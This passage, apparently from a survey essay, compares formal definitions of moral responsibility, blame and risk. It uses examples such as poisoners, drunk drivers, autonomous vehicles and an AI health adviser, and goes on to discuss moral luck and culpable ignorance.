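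This freedom affects how blameworthy the anaesthetist is. She thought the anaesthetic had a 0.1 chance of killing her patient, so δ is 0.1. If the modeller counts the lost surgery as a cost of withholding the anaesthetic, her blameworthiness is lower. If not, she is as blameworthy as a prankster who injects someone with a drug that has a 0.1 chance of killing them.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow us to judge blame by the probabilities the agent should have had, instead of the ones it did have.

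### What the agent intended

In this approach, intention does not change the degree of blameworthiness. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an agent diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Diverting it raises the man's chance of death from 0 to 1, so an agent who does so is fully blameworthy for his death. Yet most people think diverting it is reasonable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that the agent did not intend the death.

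They assume that the agent maximises expected utility. To test whether it intended to affect an outcome, they suppose that the outcome would have been the same whatever the agent did. If some other act would then have been at least as good by the agent's own values, the agent intended to affect that outcome. If the man on the side track were going to die anyway, the agent would still divert the trolley to save the five, so it did not intend his death. If the five were going to survive anyway, the agent would have no reason to divert the trolley, so it did intend to save them.

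Sometimes we have to test several outcomes together to tell what an agent intends. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, because he wants both of them dead. If only Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and if only Sibella were, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. If we test each death separately, he seems to intend neither. But if both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends both deaths.

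An agent also intends only the best result it thinks possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it.

The answers can depend on how one builds the model. In a variant of the trolley case, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the agent intends the collision but not the death. If the model has only a variable for his death, the agent intends his death.

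Neither the anaesthetist nor the prankster wants anyone to die, so intention does not distinguish them either. To tell them apart, we still have to judge whether the risk was worth taking, through the cost factor or the doxastic ought.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat moral responsibility as involving causation, blameworthiness and intention, but do not combine the three into one number. Their degree of blameworthiness is "purely prospective", so it is the same whether or not the harm occurs.

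### A poisoner with a backup

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test their measure on a case based on Frankfurt's. Black wants Jones to kill Smith and waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink. If Jones does not, Black will give him a loaded gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons the drink without prompting, and Smith dies.

The poisoning caused the death, and Jones intended it. His degree of blameworthiness is 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability he gave to Smith's dying even without the poisoning. If Jones has never heard of Black and thinks Smith would otherwise have lived, his blameworthiness is 1. If he is 90% sure that Black will succeed, it is 0.1, and if he is certain, it is 0.

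Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable. They compare it with an election in which Jones votes for Smith and the army will install Smith if he loses. They argue that if the army is certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for Smith's taking power is 0. They add that in practice nobody could be certain of this, so his blameworthiness would be above 0.

The comparison is not very persuasive. A single vote rarely decides an election, so Jones would have little blameworthiness for the result even without the army, and he may have done nothing wrong by voting, whereas a poisoner has done something terrible. The rarity of certainty does not help much, because a Jones who is 99% sure of Black has a blameworthiness of only 0.01. Chockler and Halpern's older measure instead gives Jones responsibility 1, because Black in fact did nothing and, if one holds that fixed, Smith would have lived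 without the poison. If Jones was certain of all this, his degree of blame is also 1.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, makes a similar objection with a firing squad in which every rifle has a live round. If each marksman is certain that the others will shoot, none of them thinks his own shot makes the death more likely. If responsibility requires having raised the probability of the death, then nobody is responsible, which Beckers calls "an unacceptable result". The objection seems right, because on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure a killer becomes less blameworthy as his accomplices become more reliable.

 

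One reply is that Jones can still deserve blame even if he gets a 0 for the death. Swenson (2019), in *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*, distinguishes how much blame people deserve from the events they deserve it for. In one example, John lazily decides not to rescue a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have killed him before he got there. Swenson holds that John is not responsible for the child's death but deserves as much blame as someone who could have prevented it. Similarly, Jones could deserve full blame for what he did without deserving it for Smith's death. However, Swenson's condition concerns what people can actually avoid, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's concerns what they believe they can avoid. John has a high degree of blameworthiness on their measure because he thought he could save the child.

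Their measure allows a similar reply. Jones's blameworthiness for the outcome "Smith dies of poison" is 1, even if he is certain that Black would have intervened, because Smith would then have died of a gunshot. But this makes the verdict depend on how one describes the outcome, and the critic was asking about the outcome "Smith dies".

Beckers instead changes the condition. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees had proposed that agents should minimise the probability that their act *causes* the outcome. Beckers shows that this cannot be the main test. Two assassins each have a switch, and a bomb explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn his on. He turns on his own, which raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. Because of the wiring, his switch causes the explosion only if the first switch is off, which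 has a probability of 0.4. If he left his switch off while the first was on, he would activate an extra detonator, which would also count as causing the explosion and has a probability of 0.6. Turning his switch on therefore minimised the probability that he would cause the explosion, even though it made the explosion certain.

So Beckers puts the probability of the outcome first and uses the probability of causing it to break ties. An agent who caused an outcome is responsible if an alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or if an alternative would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. The marksmen are now responsible, because each could have held his fire without making the death more likely. A Jones who is certain of Black is also responsible, if we consider only his choice about the poison. But the voter who is certain that the army will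 install Smith is responsible too, if his vote helped to cause the victory. Beckers can accept this because responsibility in his sense does not by itself imply blame.

It is less clear how responsible they are. Beckers defines the degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it. For Jones this is 0 + α × 1, or α, but Beckers does not say how large α should be.

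The definition of cause also creates a problem. Beckers cites an example by Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in shooting someone. Any one of the shots would have been fatal. Under the later definition of cause that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, only the leader caused the death. The older definition makes each follower's shot a cause with responsibility 1/2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say their measure would work equally well with other definitions, so they could avoid this result. However, a follower who was certain that the others would shoot would still have blameworthiness 0.

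### Blaming a group

The same difficulty arises when many people each do a little harm. Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten overfish, all the fish will die. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all overfish, and the fish die. Suppose each thought that every other fisherman had an independent 0.2 chance of overfishing. His own choice would matter only if exactly nine of the other 99 overfished. The probability of that, about 0.0017, is his degree of blameworthiness, although the fishermen together could easily have saved the fish.

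Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this problem and suggested that Chockler and Halpern's measures might help. Under those measures, each fisherman has a degree of responsibility of 1/91, because ninety of the others would have had to hold back before any one fisherman's choice mattered. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) applies these older measures to teams whose plans fail.

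In *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, Heitzig and Hiller (2020) reject the fishermen's excuse. They call it "dodging" when agents use a calculation to escape responsibility. They argue that because other people have free will, an agent's beliefs about what others will do should not affect how we judge the agent's own responsibility. Their measures therefore use probabilities for natural events but not for other agents' choices. Under this rule, neither Jones nor the fishermen could use what others were going to do as an excuse. But it seems too strict as a general rule. A driver who crosses on a green light relies on her belief that other drivers will stop at the red one, and that belief surely counts in her favour if one of them hits her.

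Friedenberg and Halpern still use the agents' beliefs, but they assess the group before its members. They compare how likely the outcome was with how likely it would have been if the group had coordinated, then reduce the difference by the cost of coordinating, using the same formula as for one agent. Suppose a system of fines would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 0.99 to 0.09, at a cost of 3, and *N* is 10. The group's blameworthiness is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the fishermen had no common language, coordination might have cost nearly 10, and the group's blameworthiness would be close to 0.

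They then divide the group's blameworthiness among its members with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. One imagines the group forming one member at a time, notes how much each member adds on joining, and averages over every possible order. It is the only method that meets three conditions:

- The shares add up to the group's total (Efficiency).
- Renaming the members changes nothing (Symmetry).
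- A member who adds at least as much to every subgroup in one case as in another gets at least as large a share (Strong Monotonicity).

If the fishermen are all alike, each gets 0.0063.

A committee example shows how beliefs affect each member's share of the group's blame. Seven people vote on a bill that needs four votes, and it fails. One member who voted no believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, that any *n* members could raise everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points at a cost of 100*n*, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000. If all seven had applied pressure, the bill's chance of passing would have risen by about 0.453, at a cost of 700. With *N* at 5,000, the value that fits Friedenberg and Halpern's figures, the group's blameworthiness is 0.453 × 0.86, or about 0.390, and her share is 0.073. If changing her vote would have cost only 500,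 her share would be 0.120, with the group's total unchanged. A member with the original beliefs who voted yes still has a share of 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

Efficiency is the most doubtful of the three conditions. It treats blame as a fixed amount, so each member's share tends to shrink as the group grows. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot, it is hard to see why each should be only half as blameworthy as an assassin working alone. Heitzig and Hiller mention this intuition about a pair of shooters as a reason for letting a group's responsibility add up to more than 100%. Friedenberg and Halpern themselves note that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject Efficiency, because he thinks a group can be to blame in a way that can't be divided among its members, just as the flavour of a stew can't be divided among its ingredients.

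*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) also uses the Shapley value, but with the real probabilities instead of anyone's beliefs. In its example, two autonomous vehicles approach an icy junction. If they brake, the first fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, and they crash only if neither stops. Neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which leaves 0.88 of the responsibility to divide between them.

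Given that the second vehicle did not brake, the first raised the chance of a crash by 0.8, from 0.2 to 1, by not braking. If the second had braked, the first would have raised it by 0.48, from 0.12 to 0.6. The first vehicle's share is the average of these increases, 0.64. The second vehicle's increases are 0.4 and 0.08, so its share is 0.24. The first has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, ignoring costs, the first vehicle's blameworthiness ranges from 0.48 to 0.8, depending on how likely it thought the second was to brake. Mu and Najib's method gives the first vehicle 0.64 whether it had good reason to expect the second to brake or could see that the second would not.

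## Is an agent responsible for a risk when the harm never happens?

Suppose no child had found the gun the grandfather left exposed. He would have taken the same risk, but there would be no death for him to be counterfactually responsible for. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure still applies to him, since it gives the same figure whether or not anyone dies. Other researchers have added probabilities to the strategic logics, so that an agent can be responsible for making a harm too likely. Criminal law already has offences of this kind, such as reckless driving.

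### Getting home safely after driving drunk

In *Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues describe Alice, who has been drinking and has to get home. The chance of an accident is 0.01 if she takes a taxi and 0.05 if she drives, and the highest acceptable risk is 0.02. Driving is therefore a bad choice even if she arrives safely, and taking the taxi is a good one even if it crashes.

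To describe the second case, the logic has to express that a harm was likely in a state where it did not occur. Each state therefore comes with probabilities for what could have happened instead. When Alice gets home safely after driving, "Alice has crashed" is false, but its probability is 0.05. A group of agents is responsible for exceeding an acceptable risk α of some harm if three conditions hold:

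- The probability of the harm is above α.
- One step earlier, the group had a joint action that would have kept the probability at or below α, whatever others did.
- No smaller part of the group had such an action.

If Alice drives, she is responsible for exceeding the 0.02 risk threshold whether or not she crashes, but if she takes the taxi, she is not responsible even if it crashes. *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) studies the formal properties of this definition and shows that a program can efficiently check whether a formula of the logic holds in a given model.

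Either raising or lowering α, the limit on acceptable risk, can mean that Alice is not responsible for driving drunk. If α is 0.06, driving is an acceptable risk. If α is 0.005, even the taxi is too dangerous, so she had no acceptable option and is not responsible. It is odd that a stricter limit should remove her responsibility.

The definition also gives strange results when reducing one risk increases another. Gladyshev and colleagues use an agent with three options to show that responsibility for two risks does not imply responsibility for the risk of both harms together. The agent can rule out the first harm and make the second certain, do the reverse, or give each harm a probability of 0.5. For example, suppose a dispatcher has one ambulance and two dying patients, and α is 0.1. If she sends the ambulance to the first patient, she is responsible for exceeding the acceptable risk to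 the second. If she tosses a coin, each patient has a 0.5 chance of dying and she could have reduced either chance to 0, so she is responsible for exceeding the acceptable risk to both. Yet one patient dies either way, and tossing a coin seems at least as fair as choosing.

### An adviser and a car

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, add knowledge to the logic and compare several definitions on two examples. In one, an artificial health adviser has a patient who will die with probability 0.6 if untreated. It can prescribe treatment A, B or C, which leave a probability of death of 0.55, 0.3 or 0.1. In the other, a self-driving car on a motorway has a 0.001 chance of an accident at its present speed. It can keep that speed, accelerate, which raises the chance to 0.005, or stop at a parking lot, which reduces it to 0. (These are the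 values in the formulas. The prose of the paper gives them as percentages.)

For a single agent, the four definitions are as follows:

- *Outcome*: the harm occurred, and the agent knew of an action that was certain to prevent it.
- *Threshold*: the probability of the harm is above α, and the agent knew of an action that would have kept it at or below α.
- *Minimising*: the agent knew of an action that would have made the harm less likely.
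- *Increase*: the harm is more likely than before the agent acted, and the agent knew of an action that would not have made it more likely.

The table shows when the agent is responsible, with α set at 0.2 for the adviser and 0.001 for the car.

| | Chance of harm | Outcome | Threshold | Minimising | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser prescribes A | 0.55 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Adviser prescribes B | 0.3 | no | yes | yes | no |
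| Adviser prescribes C | 0.1 | no | no | no | no |
| Car accelerates | 0.005 | if it crashes | yes | yes | yes |
| Car keeps its speed | 0.001 | if it crashes | no | yes | no |
| Car stops | 0 | no | no | no | no |

Under the outcome definition, the adviser can prescribe A and not be responsible if the patient dies, because C might have failed too. But a car that has an accident while keeping to a normal speed is responsible, because it could have stopped.

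The threshold definition gives sensible results here, but only because the thresholds suit the examples. If the adviser's α were 0.05, no treatment would be acceptable, and the adviser would not be responsible for prescribing A. Gladyshev and colleagues add that the law does not usually specify a number.

The increase definition works well for the car. Under it, however, the adviser is not responsible for prescribing A, because A lowers the risk of death from 0.6 to 0.55, even though C would have lowered it to 0.1. The result also depends on the starting probability, which the modeller supplies and which the logic does not require to be the probability of harm if the agent does nothing. If the car is already speeding, with a 0.005 chance of an accident, continuing to speed does not raise that chance. The car is therefore responsible for accelerating but not for the next hour of driving.

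Under the minimising definition, the adviser is responsible for prescribing anything but C, which seems right, but the car is responsible for not stopping. Gladyshev and colleagues suggest allowing a margin, so that an agent is responsible only if it exceeds the lowest available risk by more than a certain amount. A margin of 0.001 gives the intuitive verdict in all six rows. (The logic permits only a finite list of probabilities. For this to work, the list must include one between 0.1 and 0.3, or the adviser is not responsible for prescribing B.)

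Even with a fixed margin, the agent's reason for accepting the extra risk makes no difference. If C left survivors blind, some patients would prefer B, and an adviser that followed their wishes would still be responsible for not minimising the risk of death.

Gladyshev and colleagues conclude that different settings need different definitions, and regard the logic as their main contribution. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the adviser has to minimise risk when the car does not. The likely reason is that the adviser gives up nothing by prescribing C, whereas a car that stops does not reach its destination. An ought based on expected value can take this into account. Suppose arriving is worth 2, arriving early is worth 3, stopping is worth 0 and an accident is worth −1,000. The expected values are:

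- Keeping speed: 0.999 × 2 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.998
- Accelerating: 0.995 × 3 − 0.005 × 1,000 = −2.015
- Stopping: 0

The car should keep its speed, and if only survival matters, the adviser should prescribe C. One could then hold an agent responsible for a risk if it took more risk than it should have. This also gives the intuitive verdict in all six rows and can allow for blindness, but it requires a value for every outcome.

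### Degrees of responsibility for a risk

Some of the difficulty comes from asking for a yes-or-no answer. Mu and Najib measure a single agent's responsibility as the probability of harm given what the agent does, minus the lowest probability it could have achieved. The adviser's responsibility is 0.45 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. The car's is 0.005 for accelerating, 0.001 for keeping its speed and 0 for stopping. It is much easier to accept that a car driving normally has a responsibility of 0.001 than that it is simply responsible.

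The measure divides responsibility for a risk among several agents even if no harm follows. If the first of the two vehicles at the icy junction brakes and the second does not, the chance of a crash is 0.2, compared with 0.12 if both brake. By the Shapley calculation, the second vehicle is responsible for the whole difference of 0.08 and the first for none of it, whether or not they crash. Mu and Najib also give a yes-or-no definition, under which neither vehicle is responsible. It requires that the strategies of some group made a crash certain, and a crash is not certain here because the first vehicle will probably stop.

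*Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) uses ratios instead of differences. In its example, two agents can each try to catch a ball or leave it, and they collide if both try. Suppose each tries half the time, and on this occasion both do. Three of the four equally likely combinations would have avoided a collision. In one of those three, the second agent still tries and the first leaves the ball, so the first agent's degree of "passive" responsibility is 1/3.

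This ratio depends on how often the agents would have acted differently, not on how dangerous the act was. The underlying yes-or-no definition again requires the joint plan to make the harm certain, so the adviser would not be responsible for prescribing A. Mu and colleagues mainly want to use responsibility in planning, so that agents can weigh their expected responsibility against their expected reward before anything goes wrong. In the ball game, agents who care only about responsibility reach an equilibrium in which one tries to catch the ball and the other leaves it.

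### Being ignorant of the odds, and being wrong about them

Alice knows the true chances of an accident, as do all agents in the original version of Gladyshev and colleagues' logic. In the 2026 version, an agent may be unable to distinguish states in which the chances differ. Suppose the adviser can't tell whether its patient has an allergy that would raise the probability of death under treatment C from 0.1 to 0.9. The allergy doesn't change the risk of A or B. If the adviser prescribes A, it is responsible for not minimising the risk, because it knew that B was safer with or without the allergy. If it prescribes B, it is not responsible, because it did not know that C was safer.

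This seems right if the allergy is common. But the verdict is the same if only one patient in a million has it, because the knowledge operator does not account for probability. The driver who was 99% sure that the truck was slow had the same kind of excuse.

For groups, the 2026 definitions require every member to know that the joint action would work. Gladyshev and colleagues consider distributed knowledge, which Naumov and Tao use, too weak a basis for blame. The driver and her passenger are therefore no longer responsible as a pair, which is an improvement. But the self-driving car and truck are no longer responsible either, although each could measure only the speed the other needed and they could have told each other by radio.

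In both versions, an agent can fail to know the chance of harm but cannot be mistaken about it. An agent can know only what is true, and the probabilities in a state do not belong to any agent. The actual state always has a positive probability, so any statement with probability 1 is true.

Suppose a nurse has good evidence that one vial in a thousand in a box holds poison, when in fact half of them do. In the model, giving a random vial has a 0.5 chance of killing the patient, and the nurse knows that withholding it would reduce the chance to 0. If α is 0.01, she is responsible for exceeding it, although she thought the risk was only 0.001. Suppose another nurse believes that half the vials hold poison and gives one anyway, but the whole box is harmless. The chance of death is 0, so she is not responsible for any risk. Like the callous anaesthetist, she seems much more to blame than the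 logic can express.

A similar problem arises when the agent is uncertain about something already settled. A nurse takes a vial from a box in which half the vials contain medicine and half contain poison. If the modeller represents her uncertainty with two states she cannot tell apart, giving the vial has probability 0 of killing the patient in one state and probability 1 in the other. A nurse who happens to be holding medicine then takes no risk by giving it. To express that any nurse who gives a vial from this box takes a risk of 0.5, the modeller has to treat the contents as if chance settled them after she acted. The examples of the adviser and the car do not raise this problem, because their risks concern future events.

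### When nobody knows the odds

Heitzig and Hiller consider someone who can shoot a prisoner with a gun that may be loaded, but who has no basis for estimating how likely that is. They hold that someone who shoots is fully responsible even if the gun is empty and the prisoner lives, because the shooter had to allow for the possibility that it was loaded.

To express this, they consider every *scenario*, meaning every way of settling the facts that nobody can give a probability to. For each scenario, they calculate the lowest chance of harm the agent could achieve before and after the act. The act's *risk* is the largest increase in this chance in any scenario. If the gun is loaded, shooting raises the lowest achievable chance of death from 0 to 1, so shooting has a risk of 1. The agent's *negligence* is the risk of its act minus the smallest risk of any available act. Not shooting has a risk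 of 0, so the shooter's negligence is also 1.

If all the odds are known, there is only one scenario, and negligence for a single choice equals Mu and Najib's figure for a single agent. Heitzig and Hiller add up the figures when an agent makes several choices. In their example, a bystander sees a stranger drowning and finishes an ice cream before helping. If the stranger has a 0.3 chance of drowning in the meantime, the bystander's responsibility is 0.3 even if the rescue succeeds. If the bystander gets a second chance and still does nothing, the total rises to 1.3. Heitzig and Hiller accept totals above 1 because the bystander has failed twice.

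The measure can also compare known odds with unknown ones. Suppose the adviser can prescribe either a treatment that leaves a 0.3 chance of death or an untested drug. The drug will either cure the patient or kill them, and nobody knows how likely each outcome is.

| | Drug would cure | Drug would kill | Risk | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe the treatment | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
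| Prescribe the drug | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The adviser should prescribe the treatment. If the treatment instead left a 0.8 chance of death, its risk would be 0.8 and the drug's 0.2, so the adviser should try the drug. Heitzig and Hiller also describe a measure that considers only the best case and always favours the drug, and one that considers only the worst case and always favours the treatment. The negligence measure seems better than either, since it makes sense to try an untested drug when the alternative is nearly hopeless.

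But it has a serious fault, which appears in Heitzig and Hiller's simplified model of climate policy, set in about the 1970s. People know that emissions warm the planet, but not whether the danger is warming or a new ice age. High and low emissions could each turn out to be disastrous, so both have a risk of 1 and neither is negligent. That seems fair if nobody can find out more. Now suppose people could first find out which danger is real, but decline to. By the formula, declining has a risk of 0, because they could still choose the right level of emissions by luck. Their negligence is therefore 0 even if they guess wrong and cause a disaster. The worst-case measure does better here, because it gives a responsibility of 1 for declining to find out.

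### Two equally careless drivers

Under all these measures of risk, an agent's responsibility depends on the danger it created, not on what happened next. Many people find this hard to accept. In 1976 the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel started a debate about what Williams called "moral luck". In one of Nagel's examples, a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked kills a child who runs into the road. Another driver may be just as careless and never meet a child. We tend to judge the first driver more harshly, even though neither driver controlled whether a child would run out and we also tend to think that people can't be to blame for what they don't control.

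Nagel thought that if we stopped judging people by outcomes that depend on luck, we could not keep our other moral judgments, because people also lack control over the situations they face and much of their own character. Heitzig and Hiller cite him in support of ignoring whatever an agent does not control, but in the passage they quote, Nagel warns that doing so consistently "threatens to erode most of the moral assessments we find it natural to make".

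Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander would not, and we would think it strange if he didn't. Williams called this feeling "agent-regret". It is good evidence that results matter to the people who cause them, but not that results affect blame, since this driver is not to blame for anything.

We may judge a careless driver more harshly after an accident partly because we treat the accident as evidence of carelessness. Suppose half of all cars keep their speed, with a 0.001 chance of an accident, and half accelerate, with a 0.005 chance. Then five out of six cars that have accidents will have accelerated, since 0.005/(0.001 + 0.005) = 5/6. If we know only that a car crashed, we can reasonably suspect that it was going too fast. But this inference cannot justify different verdicts on Nagel's two drivers,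 because we already know that they were equally careless.

Michael Zimmerman replied in "Taking Luck Seriously" (2002) that luck affects what people are responsible for but not how responsible they are. In his example, two men each shoot at someone, but one bullet hits a passing bird. Only the man whose bullet hit its target is responsible for a person's death, but Zimmerman considers the two men equally to blame. Swenson's view of John, who could not have saved the drowning child, rests on a similar distinction.

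Zimmerman's distinction also suggests using both kinds of formal definition. One that requires the harm to have occurred can specify what an agent is responsible for, and a measure of risk can specify how much blame the agent deserves. The driver who killed the child may then owe the parents an apology or compensation, which the other driver does not owe anyone, without deserving more blame.

If the two drivers deserve equal blame, we still have to decide how much. A car that accelerates has a responsibility of 0.005 for an accident, whether or not it has one, while a gunman with a 0.9 chance of hitting his victim has a responsibility of 0.9 even if he misses. It seems right that the gunman is more responsible, but 0.005 may seem too low for a driver who has killed someone. Raising the figure would raise it equally for every driver who speeds and gets home safely. A defender of Zimmerman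 can reply that 0.005 of the blame for a deliberate killing is not trivial. Someone who believes in outcome luck will say that the two drivers do not deserve the same blame.

### Moral luck or legal luck?

Broersen also appeals to control when he concludes that his two drunk drivers differ in legal but not moral responsibility. He argues that they did exactly the same thing for the first kilometre, the only period in which they exercised any control. Legal and moral responsibility can differ in other cases too, as when a father is legally but not morally responsible for what his children do.

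He points out that outcome luck is a problem for consequentialists as well as for Kantians, who judge acts independently of their results. Suppose a consequentialist kills someone because he reasonably expects this to save several others, but it saves nobody. People are likely to condemn him for the result, although by his own theory he had good reason to think he was doing the right thing.

In Broersen's logic, the chance that a choice succeeds depends on the agent's beliefs. Two drivers with the same options and beliefs therefore act with the same chance of causing harm, whatever happens later. The logic can also represent the nurses who were wrong about the box of vials, as long as they did not rule out the truth completely. This is an advantage over Gladyshev and colleagues' logic when judging how much to blame someone, but the true chances matter more when judging whether someone put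 a patient in danger.

Calling the difference between the two drinkers "legal" is a less satisfying explanation. Many people think the one who killed a pedestrian did something morally worse. If they are wrong, punishing him more requires some other justification. Broersen accepts that legal responsibility must reflect some underlying moral responsibility, and that laws can't depart too far from what people think is morally justified.

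Zimmerman also accepts Nagel's point that denying that luck in outcomes affects blame moves the problem to luck in intentions and character. He is willing to deny that luck affects blame there too. He thinks that someone who would freely have shot a person, but never had the opportunity, can be as much to blame as someone who did. By the same reasoning, a man who would have driven home drunk if the bar had not run out of beer is as much to blame as one who did.

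Measures of risk do not go this far, because they apply only to choices an agent has made. This limit is reasonable because both of Broersen's drinkers decided to drive, and we can judge that decision without knowing how the journey ended. The man in the bar with no beer made no such decision, so we could blame him only by predicting what he would have done. Limiting blame to actual choices does not fully answer Nagel, since whether someone ever faces the decision is still a matter of luck, but it lets us reject outcome luck without blaming people for things they never did.

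## When is an agent to blame for its own ignorance or mistake?

W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that was not very well built. He doubts that it is seaworthy and considers paying for an overhaul. But he tells himself that the ship has come home from many voyages, that Providence will look after the passengers, and that he should trust the builders. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance.

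By then, sending the ship was the best choice given his own probabilities. He did what he doxastically ought to have done, so he seems to have the same excuse as the misled anaesthetist. But Clifford thinks he was guilty of the deaths, because he had no right to his belief on his evidence. Clifford adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The anaesthetist who misread her patient's chart raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If a belief excuses people no matter how they formed it, they can escape blame by being careless about what they believe.

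### Tracing blame to an earlier failure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things that people may need to be aware of to be blameworthy for an act: what they are doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives. The careless anaesthetist does not realise that her patient has eaten or that the anaesthetic will kill him, so she seems to be unaware of at least what she is doing and its likely consequences.

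Awareness here need not be knowledge, as suggested by the case of the poisoner who had not tested her vial. The philosopher Gideon Rosen makes the same point with the example of Dorfman, who kills his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling would-be poisoners sugar instead. For this reason, philosophers writing on the subject usually treat ignorance as the lack of a true belief, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*.

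Most of them also think that ignorance does not fully excuse people who are to blame for it. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, imagines Ed, who walks through some woods without realising that they are private. Ed is to blame for trespassing if the boundary was well marked and he negligently failed to notice the signs, but not if he watched for signs and still missed them. In the first case, his blame for the trespass derives from his blame for an earlier failure, and finding that failure is called tracing. Holly Smith calls the earlier act or omission that leaves someone ignorant a "benighting act".

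Tracing explains how the shipowner can be to blame for the deaths even though he thought the ship was safe. It doesn't follow that the deaths make him *more* to blame than he already was for suppressing his doubts. *Culpable Ignorance* concludes that no argument, even with the help of moral luck, shows that people deserve extra blame for the later results of an earlier culpable choice. Zimmerman rejects outcome luck even for consequences that people foresee, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. Both positions fit Clifford's view that a safe voyage would not have made the owner less guilty.

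### How far back does the blame go?

Tracing has a surprising result if the earlier failure was also due to ignorance. Zimmerman published an argument to this effect in 1997, and Rosen developed his own version in 2004. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it from four premises, which can be named as follows:

- *Acts*: people are to blame for a wrong they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
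- *Ignorance*: they are to blame for the ignorance only if it came from a benighting act that they did in full awareness.
- *Awareness*: full awareness includes consciously believing, at the time, that the act is wrong all things considered.
- *Parity*: all this applies to ignorance of right and wrong as well as to ignorance of facts.

The second premise rests on the idea that people can't simply decide what to believe. If they are to blame for a belief, it must be because of something they did or failed to do. Applied to the careless anaesthetist, the argument runs like this:

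1. She is to blame for giving the anaesthetic only if she is to blame for not knowing that her patient had eaten.
2. She is to blame for not knowing this only if she is to blame for something that led to it, such as skimming the chart.
3. If she skimmed it while thinking that she ought to read it properly, she is to blame. If that never occurred to her, she is to blame for skimming only if she is to blame for not realising that she should take more care.
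4. Perhaps she failed to realise this because she had skipped a training session. But then we have to ask whether she knew at the time that she ought to attend.
5. Wherever the search leads, it can end in blame only at something she did against her own better judgment. If there was no such act, she is not to blame for any of it, including the patient's death.

Philosophers call acting against one's better judgment *akrasia*. Zimmerman suspects that most ignorance does not begin with an akratic act, in which case most people who do wrong in ignorance are not to blame. Rosen concludes that we can never be confident that anyone is to blame, because we cannot tell whether an act was akratic. People often persuade themselves at the last moment that what they are doing is not wrong.

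The shipowner may have done this. He is to blame if he knew, while calming himself, that he ought to have the ship inspected, but under the argument he is not to blame if each comforting thought seemed reasonable when it came to him.

Parity extends the argument to people with bad values. One of Rosen's examples is an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughters', because he and everyone he takes seriously assume that this is how to treat girls. Rosen thinks the father wronged his daughters, but that it would be unreasonable to blame him for not seeing through an assumption that geniuses and activists took decades to overturn.

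Rosen's claim about akrasia is the easiest part of his argument to reject. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, points out that when he eats a third helping of ice cream in a week, he often knows perfectly well that he shouldn't. People who feel guilty while doing something usually think it is wrong, so their guilt is evidence of akrasia, though not proof. This answers the claim that we can never identify akratic acts, but not the claim that they are rare.

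### Which premise is false?

The argument's weakest point seems to be that it treats awareness as all or nothing. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero holds that people can be to blame if they think an act may well be wrong and do it anyway, even if their uncertainty is not their fault. He therefore rejects both Awareness and Acts. Many agents in formal models are uncertain but aware of the risk they take. If a nurse gives a vial that she thinks has a 0.1 chance of holding poison, for example, we can judge her choice without tracing. We need tracing only for agents whose probabilities are faulty, such as the shipowner, who persuaded himself that there was hardly any risk.

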